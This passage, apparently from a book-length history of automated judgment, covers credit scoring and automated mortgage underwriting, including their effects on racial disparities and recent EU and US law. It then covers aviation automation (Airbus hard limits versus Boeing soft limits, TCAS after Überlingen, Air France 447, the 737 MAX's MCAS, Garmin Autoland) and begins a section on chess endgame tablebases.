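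Mortgages followed in the mid-1990s, at the urging of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two companies that bought most of them. Both were chartered by Congress, and they buy home loans from lenders and package them into securities for investors. When interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, so many homeowners wanted to refinance that approved loans took an average of two months to complete. In 1995 Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, a program that assessed the borrower's credit record, income and savings, along with the value of the property. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter came soon afterwards. By 2002 about two-thirds of new home mortgages went through one of these programs or a lender's own equivalent, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

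Lenders did not trust the new systems at first. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) describes doubts about their accuracy and concerns that they would raise costs or harm poorer borrowers. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both companies for written assurances that the systems would benefit borrowers. The savings soon became clear. A Fannie Mae study reported in Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) put them at about $1,300 per loan for lenders that ran the software while the customer was applying. Fannie Mae had its own software to promote, but few people disputed that the programs were faster and cheaper.

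The software had more authority to approve a loan than to refuse one. Loan Prospector rated an application either "accept" or "caution", and Freddie Mac insisted that the program never denied anyone. A "caution" meant more documents, higher fees or a closer look by an underwriter, the employee who assesses the risk of a loan. The Boston Fed described a vast middle group of "maybes", for whom an underwriter had to decide whether an applicant's strengths made up for the weaknesses. Practice varied more among credit card companies. Some automated nearly every decision, while others automated only the clearest approvals and refusals.

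### Freddie Mac's test against human underwriters

Freddie Mac had an unusual chance to compare Loan Prospector with human underwriters. In 1995 it bought nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender had made under a scheme for poorer borrowers. Human underwriters had rated each loan as acceptable or doubtful. Freddie Mac researchers later ran the same applications through a reconstruction of the 1995 version of Loan Prospector, and followed the loans until 2001 to see which fell 90 days behind. Gates and colleagues report the results with the average delinquency rate set to 1.00.

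| Program's rating | Underwriters' rating | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |

The underwriters and the program disagreed about almost half the loans, and the program was right far more often. With the rows combined, borrowers whose loans the underwriters had accepted fell behind at 1.03 times the average rate, and those whose loans they had doubted at 0.96 times, so the underwriters' ratings did almost nothing to predict who would fall behind. Borrowers whose loans the program rated "caution" fell behind nearly eight times as often as those whose loans it accepted.

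This gap is much larger than in most comparisons between formulas and experts, and there are reasons to treat it with caution. The researchers worked for the company that owned the program. All the loans came from one scheme, which had deliberately relaxed the usual standards, so the underwriters' experience may have been a poor guide. The comparison also includes only loans that were made, so the table would not show any skill the underwriters had at spotting hopeless applications.

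Later versions accepted more people. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of the low- and moderate-income households that sought a mortgage through the program in 2002, and the 2002 version would have accepted 83%. Freddie Mac attributed the increase to better prediction, which it said identified safe borrowers whom earlier methods had missed. The 2000 version accepted 87% of the test loans and still separated them well by risk. But an approval rate can also rise because a lender is willing to take more risk, and loans made in the early 2000s were not really tested until house prices fell several years later.

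### The applicants whose repayment nobody sees

Lenders can learn about repayment only from the people they lend to, which is known as the problem of selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people without bank accounts apply for loans. A good officer knows that 200 of them have secure jobs at a local factory and lends only to those. Five per cent of the 200 default, about the same rate as among borrowers with accounts, so a statistician who builds a scorecard from these loans gives no penalty for lacking an account. The lender then dismisses the officer and uses the scorecard to lend to all 1,000. If a quarter of the other 800 default, the overall rate is 21%, because the low rate in the old data depended on the officer's choice of borrowers.

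Durand's results show signs of this. Income seemed unimportant after lenders had screened out people who earned too little. Borrowers with three or more co-signers were poor risks, even though each co-signer gives the lender another person to collect from. Durand explained that lenders demanded more security from people they already distrusted.

The opposite mistake, refusing someone who would have repaid, is harder to detect. If a lender always refuses a certain group, it has no records of how they would have repaid. Durand warned that past loans were of limited use to a lender that wanted to expand, since it had to find out "which of the borrowers hitherto excluded" it could safely accept. He suggested making experimental loans or following another lender that had already relaxed its standards. Both suggestions remain sensible, and credit bureaus help with the second, because an applicant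 whom one lender refuses may borrow elsewhere and leave a record. Many lenders also estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but they can't check the assumptions behind those estimates without the missing outcomes.

Lenders can afford to experiment because each loan is small. With the profit figures used earlier, a lender that accepted 400 people with Ben's score to see what happened would expect to lose about $8,000. If they repaid better than predicted, the lender would have found a new group of profitable customers. Commercial lenders therefore have a motive to look for applicants they wrongly refused, at least when lending to them would be profitable.

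### What scores did to differences between groups

For decades nobody knew much about how credit scores affected different races, partly because the law generally barred lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. Congress therefore ordered a study, which the Federal Reserve Board published in August 2007. The Board's staff obtained the anonymous credit records of 301,536 people in June 2003 and again in December 2004, and matched them with Social Security Administration data on race, sex and other characteristics.

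Within every group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on payments. Average scores were substantially lower for Black and Hispanic people than for white and Asian people, and for adults under 30 than for older adults. Among people with similar scores, Black borrowers fell behind more often than others, and recent immigrants less often. Whether such a score is fair depends on which of several conflicting definitions of fairness is used.

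Critics suspected that some facts used in the scores predicted default only because they were proxies for race. To test this, the staff refitted their model using people of a single race, among whom such a proxy would no longer predict default. The scores hardly changed. A similar test for age found that the length of a person's credit history was partly a proxy for age. The staff could not simply drop it, because it also predicted repayment among people of the same age.

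The race test addresses a narrower question than many critics were asking, and Kumar and colleagues doubt the Board's definition of a proxy. A missed payment may pass the test because it predicts default equally well among Black and white borrowers, yet be more common among Black borrowers because they have less family wealth to fall back on. The score would then predict accurately from the results of earlier disadvantage, and pass that disadvantage on, without treating race as a reason for refusal.

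In mortgage data from 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) could explain most of the gap by credit scores, debts and other risk factors, including the automated systems' recommendations. About 2 percentage points remained unexplained for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of the early 1990s, when people still assessed mortgages by hand, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

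Some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points probably reflects risks missing from the data, since the gaps were largest at lenders that were strict with everyone. Automation can't be credited with all of the improvement, because regulators also watched mortgage lenders closely over those years. Lenders still often refuse people whom the software would approve. Even so, the change seems to have removed much of the unequal treatment of similar applicants while leaving large differences in who gets a loan.

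Better models may not close the rest of the gap. Credit scores are less accurate for historically under-served groups, and Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) traces this mainly to the records. Many people in these groups have thin files, with too few past loans to reveal much, and a better formula cannot make up for the missing information. Consistent with this, Bhutta and colleagues cite work by Fuster and others (2022) in which more sophisticated risk models reduced differences in refusals only slightly.

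Lenders can instead look for new information, which can fill out a thin credit file but also introduce a new proxy for traits such as race. The Federal Reserve Board suggested adding rent and other regular bills to credit files, which might especially help recent immigrants. The online lender Upstart used applicants' education in its model. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency now responsible for Regulation B, formally assured Upstart that it would not take action against the company, but several senators objected that using education could work against minorities.

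Two other complaints apply to scores of every kind. The first is that credit files contain errors. The industry replies that consumers may inspect and correct their files, which is a real protection but leaves the work to the person the error harmed. The second is that scoring companies keep their formulas secret. The Federal Reserve Board accepted this but pointed out that loan officers' methods were also opaque, and probably inconsistent even within one bank. The comparison is reasonable, but one officer's hidden prejudice affected the customers of one branch, while a flaw in a national score can affect a person's applications to almost every lender.

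### The law from 2023 to 2026

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The case concerned someone who was refused a loan after the lender received a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

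SCHUFA's score was formally advisory, but the court treated it as the decision because of how lenders used it. Such a score is lawful only under certain conditions, for example when national law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. It also requires safeguards, which in cases of consent include the right to human intervention.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had used her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is more than an American list of reasons provides. If the assessor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show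 them to a court or regulator, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

In the United States, the government has withdrawn a way of challenging credit scores. The CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, and adopted the change in April 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the agency had told Congress it was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

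A scorecard seldom contains evidence of anyone's intentions, so this change to Regulation B protects scoring systems in particular. Under the old test, a lender might have had to adopt an equally accurate model that refused fewer minority applicants. Lenders no longer have that reason under Regulation B to look for such a model. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, so the change matters most for other kinds of credit. Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit.

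The rule may not last in its present form. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts asked a federal court to overturn it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), their lawyers' announcement, argues that discrimination persists in disguised forms in financial products that use AI. The suit was the second of its kind, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

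### Why lenders, regulators and borrowers accepted scoring

Lenders accepted scoring because they could see that it made money. A bank, like an insurer, pays for its own mistakes and counts them. Bank managers also made the choice themselves, whereas in many clinics it lay with the people who would lose authority. Scoring gave these managers control over loan officers whose judgments they had struggled to supervise. In mortgage lending, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae could influence the whole industry through the loans they agreed to buy.

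Regulators could examine a scorecard in ways they could not examine an officer's thinking. They could check which facts the scorecard used, test it on past loans and count how often employees overrode it. Regulation B gave lenders the criteria for a sound system in advance, and Congress had set out to stop discrimination by people.

Borrowers had the least say in the shift to scoring, but they got decisions in minutes instead of weeks, and credit became easier to obtain. The share of American families with debt rose between 1983 and 2004, most steeply for bank and travel cards, although the Federal Reserve Board could not separate the effect of scoring from those of deregulation and other changes. It found no compelling evidence that scoring had helped any one group much more than others. Applicants who were refused could learn the main reasons, correct their files and try another lender.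 They could not easily avoid being scored, because the next lender would probably consult the same credit bureaus.

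## Autopilots, flight envelope protection and the pilot's power to override, 1914 to 2026

Airline pilots were well placed to resist machines. They had strong unions and legal command of the aircraft, and they were on board if the machine got something wrong. Aviation still handed three jobs to machines. Autopilots carry out the pilot's instructions, flight envelope protection limits unsafe commands, and a collision-avoidance system called TCAS issues instructions that can override an air traffic controller's. Pilots welcomed autopilots but argued for years about envelope protection. TCAS instructions were given clear priority over controllers' instructions only after a collision that killed 71 people.

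### Machines that follow instructions

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands in the air, while his mechanic stood on the wing. Sperry's autopilot used gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their orientation when the aircraft tilts. Whenever the aircraft tilted, the autopilot moved the control surfaces to level it. This relieved the pilot of a tiring task, but the pilot still chose where to go and could switch the autopilot off.

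Automatic landing required more trust. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident at Heathrow became the first airliner to touch down automatically on a scheduled passenger flight. The autopilot followed radio beams towards the runway and raised the nose just before touchdown. Airlines wanted the system for fog, when pilots see too little to check the autopilot in time. The Trident therefore carried three autopilot channels, so that two could outvote one that failed. Pilots kept the authority to attempt or abandon the landing, even when they had little information to judge it by.

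### How an Airbus limits the pilot's command

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, went further because its computers could block part of a pilot's command. In a fly-by-wire aircraft like the A320, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which then move the control surfaces. Flight envelope protection is software in those computers that keeps the aircraft within safe limits.

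Load factor, measured in g, is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in level flight, and at 2.5 g everyone on board feels two and a half times as heavy. Too high a load factor can break the aircraft. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls, meaning that the air no longer flows smoothly over it and much of the lift disappears.

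An A320 pilot flies with a small stick beside the seat. In normal operation, the pilot pulls it back to request a load factor and moves it sideways to request a rate of roll. The computers compare the request with the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack, reduce it if it would exceed a limit, and move the control surfaces accordingly. These are hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed by using more force. Most of the following figures are for the A330, a larger Airbus with the same kind of protection, and come from *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the American pilots' union ALPA.

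| Quantity | Limit in normal operation |
|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g, or +2 g to 0 g with the flaps extended |
| Bank | 67° to either side; beyond 33°, the aircraft rolls back to 33° if the pilot releases the stick |
| Pitch | 30° nose up and 15° nose down |
| Angle of attack | A maximum slightly below the angle at which the wing stalls |
| Speed | About 16 knots above the normal maximum, even with the stick fully forward |

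Which limit applies first depends on speed. Suppose an aircraft stalls at 120 knots in level flight. The maximum lift from its wings grows with the square of speed, so at 240 knots they could produce (240/120)² = 4 g, but the load limit holds a pilot who pulls the stick fully back to 2.5 g. At 150 knots the wings could produce only (150/120)² = 1.6 g before stalling, and the angle-of-attack limit stops the aircraft slightly short of that. The load limit applies first above 120 × √2.5, or about 190 knots. The bank limit roughly matches the load limit, since a level turn at 67° requires 1/cos 67°, or about 2.6 g.

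If the angle of attack rises too far or too fast, the protection also sets the engines to full take-off thrust, wherever the pilot has set the levers.

In a talk for the Flight Test Safety Committee, former Airbus test pilot Terry Lutz described how engineers set the angle-of-attack limits. They find the stall angle for every arrangement of flaps, landing gear and thrust, and leave a margin below it that has to be small enough for pilots to manoeuvre freely. Test pilots then test the limit with sudden pulls and rolls. One regulator's pilot slowed an aircraft rapidly and then pulled the stick fully back, a combination Airbus had not planned for. The protection handled this after minor adjustments. Engineers and regulators thus make much of the judgment about what is safe years before the flight, and the computers apply it.

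The computers can apply flight envelope protection only if they have reliable data on how the aircraft is flying. They receive speed and angle of attack from three sets of sensors and can discard one that disagrees with the other two. If the remaining two also disagree, the computers have no majority to follow and switch from "normal law", the fully protected mode, to "alternate law", which drops some or all of the protections. Further failures can lead to "direct law", in which the stick moves the control surfaces without any protection. Airbus states that the normal protections remain after any single failure but may be lost after certain combinations of failures.

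### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing instead chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, which entered service in 1995. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the control column becomes harder to move and warnings appear, but a pilot who keeps pulling can still stall or overstress the aircraft. Pilots can also use a guarded overhead switch, which the Airbus design did not have, to turn off the main flight computers and control the surfaces directly.

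Boeing's limit therefore holds unless the pilot overrides it, whereas the Airbus limit is binding in normal operation. The choice may have depended partly on hardware. Rogers mentions unpublished research suggesting that rising resistance works poorly on a stick that moves only a short distance, so Airbus may have had little alternative to a binding limit once it had chosen a small sidestick.

### The pilots' case for the last bit of performance

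Rogers, an A320 captain, thought that envelope protection let pilots manoeuvre harder and more precisely, and that it should be standard, but he objected to pilots having no way to override it in an emergency. Airliners are designed for 2.5 g, but the rules require their structure to withstand 50% more, or about 3.75 g. Rogers wrote that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact", so a pilot diving towards the ground might reasonably accept damage to the aircraft to avoid a crash.

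Rogers also argued that an aircraft gets stronger relative to its weight as it burns fuel. An A320 that takes off at 169,750 pounds and later weighs 130,000 would reach the same total load at 3.75 × 169,750/130,000, or 4.9 g. He admitted that nobody had done the engineering analysis to support that figure. Parts such as engine mounts do not get stronger as the fuel tanks empty, so the 4.9 g figure is best treated as a reason to do research.

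In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, recounts how the autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its authority and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in two minutes. The crew pulled about 5 g while recovering, which tore off parts of the tail. They landed in San Francisco.

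The broader argument against hard limits was that designers make mistakes. A hard limit assumes that engineers have foreseen every situation in which a pilot might need to exceed it, and Rogers gave examples where they had not. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and skimmed over the water. Its software allowed reverse thrust and full braking aids only when both main wheels carried enough weight, which they did not at first. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Flight tests of the F-16 fighter, which also had hard limits, uncovered a deep stall that its designers had not predicted. The software prevented the control movements needed to escape, so the manufacturer added a manual override.

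American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Rogers asked how a pilot could have final authority if software limited what he could do to avoid a collision. His question isn't quite settled by the law, since an aircraft's design has always limited what pilots can do with it. But the wings can sometimes produce more lift than the 2.5 g limit permits, so an engineer has decided that the pilot may not use all of it.

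Some limits were unrelated to structural safety. One airline had restricted the engines of its A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. Rogers attributed such restrictions to the airlines' wish to save fuel and prolong engine life. On the MD-90, by contrast, a pilot could push the levers through a bar to get emergency thrust. Rogers had a strong point here, because a limit that saves the airline money reflects a value judgment that the pilot may never have accepted.

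### Airbus's case for a hard limit

Rogers had judged the system by how well it allowed recovery, but John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, answered that it was designed to keep aircraft out of situations that called for more than 2.5 g. He told Evans that on an Airbus, the low-speed protection would have let the aircraft descend to keep its speed up, so the 1985 dive would not have begun.

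Lauber also argued that envelope protection lets pilots react without hesitating. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead must pull hard enough to clear it, but not so hard that the aircraft stalls or breaks. Few airline pilots ever practise near the 2.5 g limit. On an Airbus, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers keep the aircraft within its limits. Lauber compared the system to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot can by controlling the brake pressure manually. Rogers replied that pilots can switch anti-skid off.

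A simple calculation shows how much hesitation matters. Imagine an aircraft diving at 30° and 290 knots. If its speed stays constant and the full load factor comes on immediately, the height it loses while levelling out is:

- Height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos 30°)/(n − 1)], where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and n is the load factor

The aircraft loses about 640 feet in a 2.5 g pull-out and about 355 feet at 3.75 g, and the 285-foot difference could save everyone on board. But the aircraft is descending at about 245 feet a second, so starting the 2.5 g pull 1.2 seconds earlier reduces the loss by as much. Whether the hard limit helps or harms in such a dive therefore depends largely on how long pilots would hesitate without it.

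Rogers and colleagues compared the two designs by flying simulated escapes from high ground in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777, starting from a gentle descent. American airlines were then teaching pilots of every type to raise the nose at about 3° per second. None followed Airbus's advice to pull the stick fully back, because they did not consider it prudent. In landing configuration, the A330 lost 75 feet with the gradual pull and 35 feet with the full pull. By the time the gradual pull had returned the aircraft to its starting height, it would have been 115 feet higher with the full pull. United Airlines changed its procedure as a result.

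Rogers and colleagues found no distinct advantage for the 777's soft limits, which pilots can override. In the manoeuvre they tested, pilots got more consistent results in the Airbus and reached their targets sooner. The team still preferred soft limits, in case of rare situations that designers had not foreseen, but acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment. Their preference was reasonable, since a planned test can hardly reproduce an unforeseen emergency.

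Rogers proposed keeping the hard limits and adding a button that would allow an extra half g with each press. Lauber objected that half a g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". Airlines would also have to train pilots to use the button, with no data on when it would help.

### What the accident record can and cannot settle

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares generations of airliners. The rate of fatal accidents caused by loss of control in flight is 91% lower per flight in the fourth generation, which has fly-by-wire protection, than in the third, which mostly has conventional controls. By the end of 2025, fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights and had gone ten years without a fatal loss-of-control accident.

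The figure cannot settle the dispute between Rogers and Lauber, because the fourth generation includes the 777 and 787 with their soft limits. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from envelope protection. Fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, were 60% rarer in the newer generation too, although limits on bank and pitch do little to prevent them. Airbus credits that drop to systems that manage an aircraft's energy, and acknowledges that training, regulation and safety culture have also improved. Safer airlines may also be more likely to fly newer aircraft.

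Airbus's categories may favour flight envelope protection. Airbus counts accidents due mainly to a system failure separately from loss of control, so the 91% figure might not include a crash caused by faulty protective software. The third generation in its classification also includes the 737 MAX, whose two fatal crashes involved that kind of fault.

A comparison of two direct rivals is less favorable to envelope protection. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 14 fatal accidents that destroyed an aircraft of the original A320 family, and 11 for the 737 Next Generation, which has conventional controls. The rates are about 0.07 per million departures for the A320 family and 0.08 for the 737. However, these figures cover every cause, and the A320 began service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so the similar rates could conceal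 a real advantage for the Airbus.

Both manufacturers left out the June 2025 crash of an Air India 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Fatal accidents are now so rare that one or two can change a comparison. The airline association IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Envelope protection has probably prevented many stalls and upsets, but the accident record does not show that hard limits are safer than soft ones.

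### Überlingen and the choice between two voices

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they would meet by dividing their distance by their closing speed. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. At cruising height, TCAS issues an instruction about 35 seconds before they would meet, when they are still nearly nine nautical miles apart. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots normally carry out the manoeuvre, although the autopilot can do it on some newer aircraft.

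The United States required TCAS on large airliners from the end of 1993, but international rules did not make clear what a pilot should do if TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were injured when one jet dived to avoid the other.

The same conflict killed all 71 people aboard two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev carrying many schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, with some of his equipment disabled for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, who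 could not see these instructions, repeated his own. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, the DHL crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided.

The Tupolev crew had some reason to obey the controller over TCAS. German investigators found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's own manual treated the controller as the main safeguard. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller while the other crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev would have passed below the other aircraft if both crews had obeyed the controller, and above it if both had obeyed TCAS.

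In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, ruled that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to direct an aircraft that is responding to TCAS. For the rule to work, every crew had to obey the same source, but that source did not have to be better than controllers in general. TCAS was the better choice because it updates about once a second and coordinates with the other aircraft.

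Obeying TCAS can injure people on board, sometimes in a manoeuvre that wasn't needed. Boeing's list of accidents in 2025 includes two, one on a 737 and one on an A320, in which someone was seriously hurt while the crew responded to an instruction during cruise. But if one crew refuses its instruction while the other crew obeys, the two aircraft can collide.

### Air France 447 and the loss of protection

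On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 from Rio de Janeiro flew into storms over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law, which had no protection against a stall. Reliable airspeed readings returned after about a minute.

By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and slowing. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft fell for more than three minutes with its nose up, at an angle of attack that Lutz puts at about 40°. All 228 people on board died.

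The stall warning made the confusion worse. Below a certain measured speed, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. The two sidesticks were not mechanically linked, so the other pilot could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back.

In normal law, holding the stick fully back is a safe way to get maximum climb performance, and Rogers had urged American airlines to teach it for escapes from terrain, but in alternate law it can stall the aircraft. Nobody can be sure that habits learned under protection caused the pilot to pull back, but the design returned full responsibility to the crew when their instruments were least reliable. Lutz also thought the designers had probably been wrong to let the horizontal tail move so far in the nose-up direction while the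 pilot kept pulling.

Airlines replaced the type of airspeed tube involved, and regulators put more emphasis on practising stalls and manual flying at high altitude, which pilots need when the limits no longer apply. These changes left open whether the limits should be hard or soft.

Protection can also do harm by staying on when its data are wrong. In 2008 false readings from one of three units made a Qantas A330 pitch down twice over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. In 2014 two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 gave matching readings, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third and lowered the nose as if the aircraft were stalling. The crew pulled back to stop the descent, and later switched off part of the air data system to force the aircraft into alternate law. They could override the protection, but the method was not obvious, which gives some support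 to Rogers's wish for a simple button.

### The 737 MAX and a system pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The MAX was otherwise largely conventional and lacked the flight envelope protections of an Airbus or a 777.

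MCAS took its angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single false reading could trigger it. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5°, and if the pilot corrected this with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It assumed that a crew facing a malfunction would quickly recognise a familiar fault, runaway trim, and turn off the electric trim with two switches. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew did so with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next day another crew on the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

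Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then reminded pilots to use the switches. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew tried them when a sensor failed. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand, so they restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The formal right to override was of little use to crews who had only a few seconds to respond and faced several conflicting alarms. The Lion Air crew had also been given no explanation of the system they were trying to override.

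Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. By the time the FAA cleared it to return in November 2020, Boeing had reduced MCAS's authority. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they differ by 5.5° or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never move the tail so far that a pilot cannot counter it by pulling back on the column. MCAS now follows Boeing's usual principle that a pilot can overpower the automation. Pilots also had to learn about MCAS and train in a simulator.

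### Emergency landings and a recall, 2025 and 2026

Garmin's Autoland goes beyond TCAS and envelope protection by taking over the whole flight. It is meant for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself. It then chooses an airport, talks to air traffic control by radio and lands the aircraft. More than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). American and European regulators had approved it for another model, the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, a month earlier.

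Autoland has had only one recorded emergency activation since it was certified in 2020. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN (2025) reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and that Autoland engaged automatically. It broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, which was untrue, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

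The pilots could have taken back control but left the system engaged "due to the complexity of the specific situation", their company told The Air Current. Regulators had certified the system for a slightly different use. The company cited the pilots' emergency authority under the same regulation that Rogers had used to argue for an override, and told King Air Magazine that they had been ready to resume manual control. The pilots used their final authority to let a machine finish the flight. One successful landing is poor evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of landing safely on its first attempt.

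Older systems also had weaknesses their designers had not foreseen. On 30 October 2025, more than 37 years after the A320 entered service, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people needed hospital treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in a flight control computer. In late November it told operators of about 6,000 A320-family aircraft to change the software or hardware before flying passengers again.

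### Why pilots accepted some systems and fought others

Pilots accepted autopilots easily because the devices did the work without evaluating the pilot, who could disconnect them with one movement. TCAS intruded more, since its instructions became close to binding. But it had information that the crew lacked about what the other aircraft's system was instructing its pilots to do. It issued instructions only in rare emergencies, and pilots usually still flew the manoeuvre themselves. Controllers lost more authority to TCAS than pilots did.

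Hard limits in envelope protection gave engineers who were not on board the final say over how hard a pilot could pull on the controls. Judging how hard one can safely pull is a central flying skill, and pilots remained legally responsible for the result. Rogers's union was not hostile to the technology, and manufacturers sometimes listened to the union. McDonnell Douglas gave MD-90 pilots access to full reverse thrust at low speed after the union suggested it, and Airbus and Boeing let Rogers's team fly their aircraft. Loan officers had no comparable way to test a scorecard or get it changed.

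The button Rogers wanted might have made hard limits easier to accept, just as students in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues accepted an algorithm's forecasts more readily when they could adjust them slightly. But a pilot who uses the button to pull an extra half g at the wrong moment may stall the aircraft, which is far worse than the slightly less accurate forecast a student risks. Airbus therefore had a better reason to refuse an override than most designers of algorithms have.

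False alarms were also a concern. In 1999 Airbus was considering making the aircraft that became the A380 climb automatically in response to terrain warnings. Rogers called it "unconscionable" to let such a system take control with no override. He had received terrain warnings at high altitude in a holding pattern, where aircraft circle one above another, because the instrument that measures height above the ground had detected the aircraft below. A pilot can ignore a false warning, but an automatic climb could send the aircraft into the one above.

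## How engines became the judges of chess moves, 1983 to 2026

Chess players could defer to machines more safely than pilots could, because the most a player could lose by trusting a bad verdict was a game. Players also had two kinds of machine verdict to consider. An endgame tablebase is a database of the proven result of every position with a small number of pieces. A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations and estimates the value of a position as a number. Players accepted the tablebase results first, although the rules of chess did not always match them.

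### Working backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built some of the first tablebases. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, passes on Thompson's explanation of the method, using the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The program lists all 1.9 million legal positions and labels them in rounds:

- It gives the label 0 to every position in which the side with the rook is already in checkmate.
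- It takes back one move by the queen's side from each of these. In every position it reaches, the queen's side can give mate at once, so the label is 1.
- It takes back one move by the rook's side from each position labelled 1. It gives the label 2 only where every legal move leads to a labelled position, so that the defender has no escape.
- It repeats the last two steps with higher numbers until a round adds no new labels.

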